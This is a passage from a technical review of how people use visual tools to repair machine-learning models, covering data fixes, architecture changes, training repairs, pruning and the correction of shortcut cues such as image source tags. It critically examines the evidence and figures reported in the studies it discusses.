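| Peeled oranges | 20 of 40 (50%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Everything else | 864 of 960 (90%) | 855 of 960 (89.1%) |
| All photographs | 884 of 1,000 (88.4%) | 889 of 1,000 (88.9%) |

The repair seems to have worked, since accuracy rose overall and by 35 points on peeled oranges. However, the new model gets at least nine other photographs wrong that the old one got right. To see where these errors fall, the practitioner has to list the photographs on which the two models differ and sort them by slice. If the errors are scattered across slices, they may be due to the randomness of training, which the practitioner can check by retraining both versions a few times. If they are nearly all bell peppers, the repair has created a new weak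 slice.

*SafeFix* (2025) shows that a model's overall accuracy can improve while its accuracy on the subset targeted for repair stays low. It used generated portraits to repair a CelebA model that did badly on red hair, brown skin and sad expressions. Adding 10,000 images of sad faces raised overall validation accuracy from 90.68% to 91.76%, but accuracy on sad faces was still only 90.66%, apparently because errors related to hair colour remained. Adding images that combined all three attributes improved accuracy on all three subsets at once.

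A similar test used ImageNet photographs, with pink objects and fabric textures as the weak points. Pink images alone reduced the number of failing rare cases from 13 to 9, fabric images alone reduced it to 10, and images of pink fabric reduced it to 7. Someone who repairs one slice at a time could easily miss such combinations.

### New features for text

Adding more examples won't fix the feature blindness that AnchorViz users searched for, because the model's inputs lack the necessary information. Suppose a classifier identifies recipes only by counting food words. A recipe and a restaurant menu with 12 food words each will get the same score, however many menus are in the training set. If the classifier also counts units such as "teaspoon" and "ounce", the recipe might have nine and the menu none, and the classifier can learn to separate them.

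A dictionary feature is a group of related words that the model treats as one input. *FeatureInsight* (Brooks, Lee and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool that helps people think of such features by looking at misclassified documents. The user compares documents the model got wrong, notices what distinguishes them, makes a dictionary, and retrains the model to see which errors remain.

Brooks and colleagues compared four versions of the display in a controlled experiment. People saw either raw text or a visual summary, with errors shown either individually or in sets. People preferred the visual summaries to raw text, and the features they created with them produced significantly better classifiers. Seeing errors in sets helped only in combination with the summaries. A set makes it easier to notice a pattern across documents, but few people can keep a dozen full web pages in mind at once.

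This is good evidence that the visualisation itself can matter, since every version let people look at misclassified documents and write features. But it dates from a time when people wrote many of a text classifier's features, and an engineer today would rarely list units of measurement to recognise recipes. For models that learn from medical records, choosing the inputs is still a practical way for people to use what they know.

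### Healthcare experts who edit patient data

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 people with experience of diabetes care to improve a model that predicts diabetes. The data covered 768 women and eight variables, such as glucose, blood pressure and age. Many values were zero where zero made no medical sense. The participants, mostly aged 18 to 29, could remove variables, set upper and lower limits for them, or let the software correct problems such as outliers. They had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy as far as they could from 80%.

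Each participant used one of three dashboards. The data dashboard showed how the values were distributed and warned of problems with data quality. The model dashboard showed the most important variables and the main rules behind the predictions. The third dashboard combined the other two.

| Dashboard | Participants who raised accuracy | Successful manual attempts | Successful automated attempts |
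|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Data | 59% | 64% | 43% |
| Combined | 89% | 75% | 59% |

People with the combined dashboard reached significantly higher accuracy than either of the other groups, though they also found the task more demanding. The difference between the data and model dashboards was not significant. (The paper gives these groups 25 and 27 members respectively, but the percentages only correspond to whole people if the sizes are the other way round.)

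In separate interviews with 30 healthcare experts, more than half said that information about the model was not enough on its own. They already had their own views on which variables mattered for diabetes, and they could not tell from a ranking what to change. One participant complained, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". Information about the data helped them more. One person who saw the extreme values suspected that they came from a fault in the system rather than from the patients.

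The software offered everyone both manual and automated changes, so the study could not compare them properly. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) made that comparison in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, with 74 other healthcare experts and the same diabetes data. Half could only edit the data by hand, and the other half could only choose from automatic corrections. Both groups saw the combined dashboard and had ten minutes.

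Among people who edited by hand, 84% improved on the starting accuracy, compared with 67% of those who used automatic corrections. A larger share of the manual editors' attempts also succeeded (71% against 51%). They used more clicks, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they retrained the model or how much they trusted it.

Participants in the 2024 study tried to raise accuracy on the test set and kept their best result, which makes improvements look more common than they are. If a fifth of the 768 patients were in the test set, one more correct prediction would raise accuracy by about 0.65 points and count as a success. If an arbitrary change had a 30% chance of beating the starting score, someone who tried three unrelated changes would have a 66% chance of at least one success. The 2025 participants also retrained repeatedly to get the highest accuracy, so the same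 concern applies unless the gains are confirmed on data from new patients.

All groups could keep their best result, so luck of this kind doesn't easily explain why the combined dashboard or manual editing did better. But neither study included people without medical knowledge or a program making random edits, so manual editing may have done better partly because it gave participants more settings to try, rather than because of what they knew about diabetes.

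Some manual edits made the model worse, and several participants worried about the risks of changing medical data. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest letting users undo changes and having a group of experts approve them. Reviewers would need to see accuracy for separate patient groups as well as overall. For example, if an expert excluded patients over 80 from the training data because their records looked unusual, the overall score might rise even if predictions for these patients became less reliable.

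## Changing the architecture and repairing failed training

When a network discards information it needs or has stopped learning, the practitioner has to change the network or the way it trains, because better data can't help. The best-known examples date from 2013 to 2019, when people designed most image classifiers by hand and a single training run could take days.

### Smaller filters for AlexNet

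AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the main ImageNet competition in 2012 by a wide margin. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know why it worked so well and how to improve it, so they visualised its filters.

AlexNet's first-layer filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that come from sampling a signal too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus traced the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, which meant that each filter moved four pixels between one position and the next.

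If a photograph has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a filter with a stride of 4 lands on pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Counted from the start of the current stripe, these positions are 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the filter's output takes 20 pixels to complete one cycle. To the next layer, the stripes appear four times as wide as they really are. A filter needs at least two samples per repeat to record a pattern correctly. A stride of 4 therefore distorts patterns that repeat more often than every 8 pixels, while a stride of 2 lowers that limit to 4 pixels.

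Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new second-layer pictures showed no aliasing, and fewer first-layer filters looked "dead". The pictures also showed that a few first-layer filters had grown much stronger than the rest, so during training they scaled down any filter whose weights had a root mean square above 0.1. Zeiler and Fergus call this step crucial but report no results from training without it.

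The table gives error rates on 50,000 validation photographs, with top-5 error allowing five guesses for each.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet as published | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| Zeiler and Fergus's replication | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned network with more filters in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The redesign lowered top-5 error by 1.6 points, or about 800 photographs. Zeiler and Fergus trained the original design themselves and came very close to the published figures, so a weak baseline can't explain the difference.

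It's harder to say how much of the improvement came from removing the aliasing. The redesigned network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer, and it had connections in layers 3 to 5 that AlexNet lacked because its designers had split it across two graphics cards. Its first layer did about 1.6 times as many multiplications, too. A 7 by 7 filter has 147 weights for a colour image, compared with 363 for an 11 by 11 filter, but halving the stride gives it four times as many positions. For comparison, just adding filters to the middle layers lowered top-5 error by another 0.5 points (last row of the table).

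A search without visualisation might have found the same design eventually. With four filter sizes and four strides to choose from, trying every combination would have meant training 16 networks. At 12 days each, that would have taken more than six months on one graphics card, so a picture that suggested which designs to try was very useful in 2013.

### Branches that learn broad groups

Alsallakh and colleagues used Blocks, their confusion-matrix tool, to watch AlexNet's errors change during training. After one epoch, the matrix had separate blocks for natural things and artefacts. Smaller groups emerged in the second epoch, and by the end most remaining errors were within narrow groups. The early layers hardly changed after the first two epochs.

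This suggested that the early layers were enough to tell broad groups apart. To check, Alsallakh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer and scored it by group, so that mistaking a beagle for a poodle still counted as recognising a dog. The early layers separated the broadest groups almost as well as the output layer did, but separating narrower groups required deeper layers.

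They then added branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers. The branch on the first layer had to sort photographs into just three groups, and branches on later layers had more groups to learn. For each layer, the researchers chose the groups that its activations separated best. In outline, training now minimised

total loss = (loss on the 1,000 classes) + (loss on the groups in each branch)

Cross-entropy on its own depends only on the probability of the true class, so it is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to a similar class or an absurd one. The branches add a penalty when the network also gets the group wrong, such as when it mistakes a beagle for a lifeboat. They also give the early layers a more direct training signal, because the gradient from a branch on the first layer doesn't pass through the seven layers above, where it could shrink.

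After training, the researchers removed the branches, which left a network of the same size and speed as the original. These are its validation errors at epoch 25, after which it did not improve:

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 42.6% | 19.6% |
| AlexNet trained with branches | 34.33% | 13.02% |

This is a much larger improvement than Zeiler and Fergus achieved, although the baseline was weaker. Measured against AlexNet's published errors of 40.7% and 18.2%, the gains are 6.4 and 5.2 points instead of 8.3 and 6.6. The baselines could differ because the two groups trained the network or cropped the test photographs differently.

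Alsallakh and colleagues also report faster convergence. Their network's top-5 error fell to 24.6% after four epochs, which sounds fast for a network of this kind. But they don't give the standard network's error at the same point, so readers can't tell how many epochs the branches saved.

They attribute the whole improvement to the class hierarchy because the finished network is otherwise identical to AlexNet. This doesn't quite follow, because the branches would have given the early layers a more direct gradient even if the groups had been arbitrary. Training another copy with random groups would have separated the two effects. It is also unclear how much the views contributed. The hierarchy came from WordNet, so someone could have thought of the branches without seeing a confusion matrix, though they would have had to guess which groups to assign to each layer.

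Alsallakh and colleagues also concluded from the views that a network should be able to classify simple objects at an earlier layer, though they did not try this change. GoogLeNet, which is deeper than AlexNet, was better overall at telling similar classes apart but worse at recognising a few simple objects, such as ping-pong balls. A classifier trained on GoogLeNet's intermediate activations recognised these objects better than GoogLeNet's own output layer did.

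### A network that stopped learning

AlexNet already worked before people improved it, but *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that failed to train. The researchers built CNNVis, a tool that groups neurons with similar activations and draws the connections between the groups as bundles of lines.

One of the experts who had helped design CNNVis had a network with ten convolutional layers and two further layers. Its error rate on CIFAR-10's small photographs was 11.3%. He removed the softmax function and replaced cross-entropy with the hinge loss, which for two classes is

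loss = max(0, 1 − t × o)

where t is +1 or −1 depending on the true class, and o is the network's score. If t is +1, a score of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.7, and any score above 1 gives a loss of zero. With this change, training got stuck at a loss of around 2.0, when the network was still far from accurate. The expert printed all kinds of debugging information, spent a long time reading it, and eventually gave up.

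With CNNVis, he found the cause in four steps:

1. He coloured the connections by how much their weights were changing. Beyond the top two layers in the picture, the lines almost disappeared, so most weights had practically stopped changing.
2. He coloured the connections by the weights themselves and saw that the overwhelming majority were negative.
3. He looked at the activations and found groups of neurons that output zero for every class. The share of such neurons grew from the lower layers to the higher ones.
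4. He checked the values going into these neurons' ReLUs, which were always negative.

#### Why negative weights stop training

Let z be the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs plus its bias, and a its activation once z has passed through the ReLU:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Above the first layer, the inputs are the outputs of other ReLUs, so none of them can be negative. If all the weights are negative and the bias is zero or below, z can't be positive and the activation is always zero. For example, inputs of 2, 1 and 3 with weights of −0.5, −0.2 and −0.1 and no bias give

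z = (−0.5 × 2) + (−0.2 × 1) + (−0.1 × 3) = −1.5

and so a = 0. Training could rescue the neuron by raising its weights, but the gradient for each weight is a product of three terms:

∂L/∂w_i = (∂L/∂a) × (slope of the ReLU at z) × x_i

The slope is zero when z is negative. Even if a higher activation would reduce the loss a lot, with ∂L/∂a = −4, the gradient for the first weight is −4 × 0 × 2 = 0, so the weight stays at −0.5. If the slope were 1, the gradient would be −8, and a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the weight to −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3.

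A neuron whose z is negative for some images can still learn from the others. If z is negative for every training image, the neuron gets no gradient and is called a dead ReLU. The weights connecting it to the layer above get no gradient either, because their input x_i is zero. If a whole layer dies, the network gives every image the same scores.

#### How batch normalisation restarts it

The expert's remedy was to add batch normalisation before each ReLU. Training processes images in batches, and this step rescales a neuron's z values using their mean μ and variance σ² within the batch:

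ẑ = (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γẑ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which scale and shift the result and usually start at 1 and 0. The ReLU then receives y instead of z.

Take a batch of four images for which the neuron's z values are −1.5, −0.5, −2.5 and −3.5. Without normalisation, the ReLU turns all four into zeros. Their mean is −2 and their variance is 1.25, so batch normalisation gives:

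| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original z | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| After batch normalisation | 0.45 | 1.34 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| After the ReLU | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are still negative, but the neuron is now active for two of the images and can learn from them. Subtracting the mean always leaves some values above zero unless all of them are equal. The neuron could still die later if training pushed β far enough below zero.

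#### What the repair achieved

The repaired network trained successfully and reached an error rate of 9.43%. That is about 1.9 points better than the original, or 190 of the 10,000 test photographs. But the two networks differ in both their loss function and their use of batch normalisation:

| | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.3% | Not reported |
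| Hinge loss | Training failed | 9.43% |

Without the missing figure, readers can't tell whether the hinge loss improved the network. Batch normalisation often improves networks that already train well, so adding it to the original network might have produced most of the 1.9-point gain, or an even larger one.

In their review, Subramonyam and Hullman describe the case as "lowering model error by 9%", but 9.43% is the error that remained. The error fell by 1.9 points from the original network's, a reduction of about 17%.

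The diagnosis is more impressive than the gain in accuracy, since the expert had already tried and failed to find the fault without the tool. A simpler picture might have been enough to find it, though. Choo and Liu (2018), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, note that TensorBoard, a standard toolkit, draws histograms of activations and gradients, and a histogram with only zeros would have been a strong clue. Liu and colleagues write that CNNVis allows "faster convergence in model construction", but they don't report how many epochs any of their networks needed.

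### Networks that are too deep or too wide

Another expert used CNNVis to study how the size of the same CIFAR-10 network affected it. He started with depth:

| Network | Convolutional layers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 7 | 11.94% |
| Original | 10 | 11.33% |
| Deep | 20 | 14.77% |

In the shallow network, the last convolutional layer had many "impure" groups of neurons, in which some neurons responded most strongly to cars and others to trucks. In the original network, all the groups in that layer looked pure. The shallow network apparently had too few layers to separate similar classes, although the two networks' errors differed by only 61 photographs.

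The deep network had the opposite problem to the network that stopped learning. In several consecutive layers, nearly all the weights were positive. Since the inputs to these layers can't be negative, z is nearly always positive and the ReLU passes it on unchanged. Without an effective non-linear step between them, two such layers can do no more than one. If the first computes 2x and the second multiplies the result by 3, a single layer could compute 6x. The expert concluded that some of the layers were redundant.

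This would explain why the extra layers didn't help, but not why the error rose by more than three points. The deep network may have been harder to train. Twenty layers is not too many in itself, since Choo and Liu mention later designs with hundreds or thousands.

The expert then varied the width, the number of neurons in each layer:

| Width compared with the original | Training loss | Test loss | Test error |
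|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.04 | 0.51 | 12.33% |
| 2 times | 0.07 | 0.43 | 11.47% |
| Original | 0.16 | 0.40 | 11.33% |
| Half | 0.34 | 0.40 | 12.61% |
| A quarter | 0.65 | 0.53 | 17.39% |

The losses alone show that the widest network overfits and the narrowest is too small to learn the task. The views gave some indication of where in each network the problem lay. In the widest network, several neurons in the lower layers detected almost the same thing, while the higher layers looked normal. In the narrowest, the lower layers looked normal, but the last convolutional layer had a neuron that responded about equally to cars and trucks.

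The expert explained that even when he knows a network overfits, "it is hard to decide which layer to narrow down or remove", and the views helped him identify candidates. Liu and colleagues don't report the obvious next step, which would have been to narrow only the lower layers of the widest network and retrain it. The comparison therefore helps to explain the effects of size, but it doesn't show whether a change based on the views would improve the network.

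### Choosing among many small networks

With CNNVis, the expert examined one network at a time. *Ablate, Variate, and Contemplate* (Cashman, Perer and colleagues, 2019) presents REMAP, a tool that trains many small networks and lets a person steer the search for a better one. REMAP starts by generating 100 random networks and training each for ten epochs, which took about four hours on a laptop. A scatterplot shows each network's accuracy and number of parameters (weights and biases). There are two other maps, one that places networks with similar layers close together and one that does the same for networks that make similar predictions.

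The user picks a promising network and can change it in three ways. In an ablation, the software removes one layer at a time and retrains the network after each removal. The software can also create variations by making random changes to the layers, within limits the user sets. Finally, the user can edit the network by hand.

Cashman and colleagues illustrate this with an invented data scientist, Leon, who needs to recognise ten kinds of sketch on old mobile phones. The accuracy figures come from real networks. Leon starts with a very small one and tries several changes:

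| Network | Parameters | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | About 1,600 | 81% |
| First pooling layer removed | 11,900 | 90% |
| Convolutional layer removed | 100 | 36% |
| More filters and stronger pooling | 6,400 | 84% |
| Edited by hand, with smaller convolutional layers | 8,300 | 91% |
| Edited by hand, with more filters and stronger pooling | 33,300 | 90% |

Leon learns from the ablation that the first pooling layer was discarding useful detail. Removing it leaves larger activation maps, so the output layer needs more weights. He compensates by using fewer filters and chooses the network with 8,300 parameters.

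The increase from 81% to 91% overstates how productive the search was. Leon deliberately started with a tiny network, and many of the 100 random ones had already reached about 90%. One of those he had set aside was about as accurate as his final choice and had 16,700 parameters. Steering the search gave him a network half that size, which is useful on an old phone but a more modest achievement than a ten-point gain in accuracy.

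Ablations can also mislead, because the effect of removing a layer depends on which others remain. When Zeiler and Fergus removed two middle layers from their copy of AlexNet, top-5 error rose by 4.0 points. Removing the two large layers near the output instead raised it by 4.3 points. Removing all four raised it by 32 points, far more than the roughly eight that someone might have expected from the separate results.

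Four experienced model builders tested an early version of REMAP on CIFAR-10. They had up to an hour to find the most accurate network they could, and then a network for a birdwatching app, which had to recognise birds and cats well with fewer than 100,000 parameters. All four chose networks for both tasks, but Cashman and colleagues don't report how accurate these were. The experts found the scatterplot useful and wanted more control. One complained that the ablations wasted time on networks that were bound to be worse, such as those without a convolutional layer. In response, Cashman and colleagues added the hand editing that Leon uses and let users choose which layers to remove.

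Cashman and colleagues conclude that REMAP is quicker and easier than either manual or fully automatic search, but they did not compare it with either, so this is still a hypothesis. All four experts doubted part of it, saying that a person would add nothing to an automatic search given clean data, enough computing power and enough time. Three thought that when resources were limited, a person could help by directing the search to the most interesting designs.

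### Removing filters from a trained network

Leon built up a small network, but practitioners often start with a large one and prune it by removing filters that contribute little. In *DeepEyes*, Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018) aimed to reveal useless filters and oversized layers while the network is still training. Choo and Liu describe a similar tool, ReVACNN, that lets people add or remove neurons during training.

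Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *CNNPruner*, present a tool for pruning a network after training. It estimates how much the loss would change without a given filter:

sensitivity ≈ |(∂L/∂f) × f|

where f is the filter's output. If the output is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.02, the estimate is 0.01, so the filter is a good candidate for removal. With an output of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, it is 0.6. The user removes filters with low estimates, retrains the network briefly to recover its accuracy, and repeats the process until the accuracy drops too far.

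In one case, manual pruning guided by visualisations reduced a network that distinguishes cats from dogs from 26.3 megabytes to 188 kilobytes. Accuracy fell only from 92.76% to 92.64%, or by about six of the 5,000 test photographs. Most of this benefit comes from pruning itself, which also works without visualisations. Li and colleagues compared manual pruning with an automatic version in which the software removed half the filters each time until the final adjustments. Manual pruning needed 91 epochs of retraining, and the automatic version needed 110. They ran each version only once and didn't test the software with a gentler schedule, such as removing a quarter of the filters each time.

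Another case provides better evidence. Li and colleagues pruned a network that sorts photographs of scenery into six classes, and its accuracy on buildings dropped sharply. They looked at buildings that the network had recognised before pruning but not afterwards. The software had removed two filters with low sensitivity that seemed to pick out buildings clearly, and had kept two others that gave noisier pictures. Li and colleagues swapped the pairs. Because retraining involves some randomness, they then ran both plans ten times:

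| Average of ten runs | Software's choice of filters | Person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on buildings | 81.46% | 86.17% |
| Accuracy on all classes | 85.18% | 85.30% |

Both plans removed the same number of filters and every run started from the same network, so it's fairly clear that the person's choice caused the improvement on buildings. Li and colleagues also counted the photographs that each plan gained and lost. On average, the person's plan got about 21 more buildings right but about 17 fewer photographs from the other classes, so it mostly moved the errors to those classes. That may be what someone wants if buildings matter more than mountains, but it does little for the network as a whole.

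The gain on buildings may also be somewhat exaggerated, because Li and colleagues chose the filters by looking at test photographs and then measured accuracy on the same test set. The software might have chosen similar filters if it had calculated sensitivity from buildings alone.

### Automatic architecture search

REMAP's designers wanted to reduce the computation needed for automatic architecture search, in which a program proposes designs, trains them, and uses the results to choose what to try next. In 2019, they cited one method that had used 1,800 GPU days (days of work for one graphics processor) and another that had used 3,150. REMAP needed only four hours of preparation on a laptop, although its networks were also much smaller.

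Those figures were already becoming a poor guide to the cost. *DARTS* (2018), a method that Cashman and colleagues cite, needed only a few GPU days to find a competitive design for CIFAR-10. Instead of training every design separately, it trains one network in which each position holds a mixture of possible operations:

output = p₁ × o₁(x) + p₂ × o₂(x) + … + p_k × o_k(x)

Each o is an operation such as a 3 by 3 filter, a 5 by 5 filter or pooling, and the proportions p add up to one. The program adjusts the proportions by gradient descent along with the weights. If the proportions end up at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it keeps the first operation and discards the other two. The operation with the largest proportion in a mixture isn't always the best one on its own, so the final design still needs separate training and testing.

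A search like this is limited to the operations someone has given it. Those operations could easily have included Zeiler and Fergus's smaller filters and stride, or batch normalisation. The search would not have found Alsallakh and colleagues' branches unless someone had thought to include extra loss functions.

By 2025, language models had loosened this restriction because they could write the code for a new design. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to an architecture, program them, run the experiments and analyse the results, without anyone having to look at a picture between experiments. The system ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU hours and produced 106 designs that its developers consider state of the art for one family of language-model architectures.

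Cashman and colleagues argued that people would still be useful because they have information that a search program lacks, such as how large a network can be or which classes matter most. Someone has to supply this information, but they don't always need a visual tool to do so. In the birdwatching task, for example, a person can tell the program to aim for high accuracy on two classes with fewer than 100,000 parameters. Visualisations are more useful when people need to see the alternatives before they can say what they want, as when Li and colleagues noticed that pruning had made their network worse at recognising buildings.

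## Correcting the reasons a model relies on

A network with a sensible architecture and correct labels can still get its right answers from an irrelevant detail. If the same detail appears in the test set, the test score won't reveal the problem. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and had excellent test accuracy on horses.

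For horse photographs, saliency maps marked the horse and rider for the network, but mostly the bottom left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming their source. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the older classifier could no longer recognise the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

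The maps only suggested that the tag mattered, and these edits confirmed it. Researchers call this kind of success a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him.

### Clustering saliency maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues drew their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's score for a class and divides it among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The software repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels, whose relevances add up to the original score.

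People first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps, which is too slow for a large data set. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which groups the maps automatically:

1. The software computes a saliency map for every image in a class, such as all the horses.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size.
3. It measures how similar each pair of maps is and clusters them.
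4. It estimates how many distinct groups there are.
5. A person looks at the groups and decides which ones reflect a good reason for the prediction.

The clustering uses a table W, in which w_ij is the similarity of maps i and j. According to the supplement to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, the software adds up each row to get d_i = Σ_j w_ij, puts these sums on the diagonal of a table D that is zero elsewhere, and computes L = D − W. If the maps formed four groups with no similarity between groups, L would have exactly four eigenvalues of zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the software looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump. Eigenvalues of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.6 would suggest four groups.

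The horse maps formed four groups. One marked horses and riders, and another marked hurdles and other signs of riding. The other two both marked the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. One cue can therefore produce several clusters, so a person still has to interpret them.

The analysis also found a fault in the neural network that people had missed when looking through the maps by hand. The network needed square images, so the software had padded the edges of those that weren't square. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected its predictions.

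*Software for dataset-wide XAI* presents ViRelAy, an interactive tool for this kind of analysis, and uses it to repeat the search for the horse tag. ViRelAy's developers recommend starting with several projections and clusterings, since some may reveal more than others.

### Adding examples in which the cue varies

Cropping the tags out of the horse photographs would be simple, but many cues are harder to remove. Another option is to add training examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes CAIPI, a method that makes such examples from a person's objections.

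CAIPI shows the person an example, the model's prediction and an explanation. The explanation comes from LIME, which hides parts of the input at random, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to estimate how much each part matters. If the prediction is wrong, the person corrects the label. If the prediction is right but the explanation marks an irrelevant part as important, the person points out that part. The software then makes copies of the example, changing that part and keeping the label. For the horse, the corner of each copy might contain a different tag, random pixels or nothing.

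Teso and Kersting tested the copies on small pictures of clothes with a grey patch in one corner. In the training set, the patch's shade depended on the type of clothing, but in the test set it was random.

| Correction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| One altered copy per training image | 82% |
| Three or five altered copies per image | 85% |
| Gradient penalty (described below) | 85% |

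The software simulated a user who objected to the patch in every training image and never made a mistake, so the experiment shows what perfect corrections can achieve. Real users would miss some patches and might object to useful parts of the picture.

The method works with any kind of classifier, but someone has to know how to change the cue without changing the right answer. This is easy for a grey patch and harder for the lighting in a photograph. The model also has to be able to learn the intended rule. In another test, two rules fitted every label equally well, and simulated corrections favoured one of them. The corrections clearly moved a model designed to rely on few features towards that rule, but had little effect on a standard version of the same model.

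### Penalising the gradient

Instead of making new examples, the practitioner can mark part of an input as irrelevant and penalise the model for being sensitive to it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train the model to minimise

L = Σ_n Σ_k [−y_nk log(ŷ_nk)] + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d [A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log(ŷ_nk)]² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first sum is the usual cross-entropy, where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives that class. The middle term penalises the model for relying on features the person has marked as irrelevant. In this term, x_nd is feature d of example n, such as one pixel, and A_nd is 1 if the person has marked that feature and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much a slight change in the feature would change the log probabilities, added up over all classes. The last term discourages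 large weights θ_i. The values λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two penalties count.

#### An example with two features

Suppose a model decides whether a photograph shows a horse from two features. x₁ is 1 if the photograph contains a horse shape, and x₂ is 1 if it has a source tag. The probability of "horse" is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 1

For a photograph of a horse with a tag, a model that relies mostly on the tag (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3) and one that relies only on the shape (w₁ = 4, w₂ = 0) both get z = 3 and p = 0.953. Their cross-entropy is therefore the same, 0.049, and ordinary training on this photograph does not favour either model.

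Now someone marks the tag as irrelevant, so A is 0 for the shape and 1 for the tag. With two classes, the derivative for the tag works out as w₂(1 − 2p). This is 3 × (1 − 1.905) = −2.715 for the tag model, and its square is 7.37. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0:

| | Tag model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Penalty | 0.074 | 0 |
| Total loss | 0.122 | 0.049 |
| Probability of "horse" for a horse without a tag | 0.50 | 0.95 |
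| Probability of "horse" for a car with a tag | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Training now favours the shape model, which also does better on the other two photographs.

The penalty, like a saliency map based on slight changes, can miss a cue that the model still uses if small changes around the values that occur don't affect the output. A cleaner map after retraining is therefore weak evidence of a repair. A better test is to add or remove the cue and see whether the predictions change.

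#### Setting the penalty

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner, as in the clothing pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training but only 55% on test images with random patches. Marking the patches as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, which matched the network's accuracy on digits without patches.

Practitioners normally choose settings such as λ₁ by validation accuracy, but this favours a weak penalty if the validation images contain the same cue. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are about the same size. In their test, setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger penalty reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

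People may not need to mark every example. In a test on tiny coloured images, about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the training set, were enough to switch the network from one rule to another. When every training batch included marked examples, 50 were enough.

### When the test set contains the same cue

A successful repair can lower the test score. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a different network on five classes from the collection with the horse tags, and it also learned to use the tag. A person marked the tag's position, and the researchers retrained the network with a gradient penalty. The saliency maps no longer highlighted the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%.

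Some of the lost accuracy may have come from tagged horses that the first network recognised only by their tags. The penalty itself may also have reduced accuracy. Separating these effects would require test photographs without tags, or with tags spread evenly over the classes.

Schramowski and colleagues found the same problem in a more realistic case, a network trained to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from infected ones. They had placed discs of leaf on a nutrient gel and photographed them at many wavelengths. The network reached 99% accuracy, which seemed suspicious because some infected leaves had no visible symptoms. Its saliency maps highlighted the leaf in healthy samples but the gel in infected ones. Measurements confirmed that the gel around infected leaves reflected light differently.

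A plant biologist looked at the maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The researchers encoded this judgement in masks, which they used to penalise the network for sensitivity to anything outside the leaf. The new network relied mainly on the leaf, and often on the spots caused by the disease, but its accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95%.

The researchers had no images without the misleading gel, so they replaced the background of the test images with average values.

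| Replacement for the background | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the areas outside the leaf | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

This is good evidence that the corrected network relied less on the gel. The size of the improvement is less certain, because neither network saw anything like the artificial backgrounds in training, and the results depend heavily on which background the researchers used. The correction did not remove all reliance on the background in a network trained on ordinary colour images, where the disease is harder to see.

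### People who redraw saliency maps

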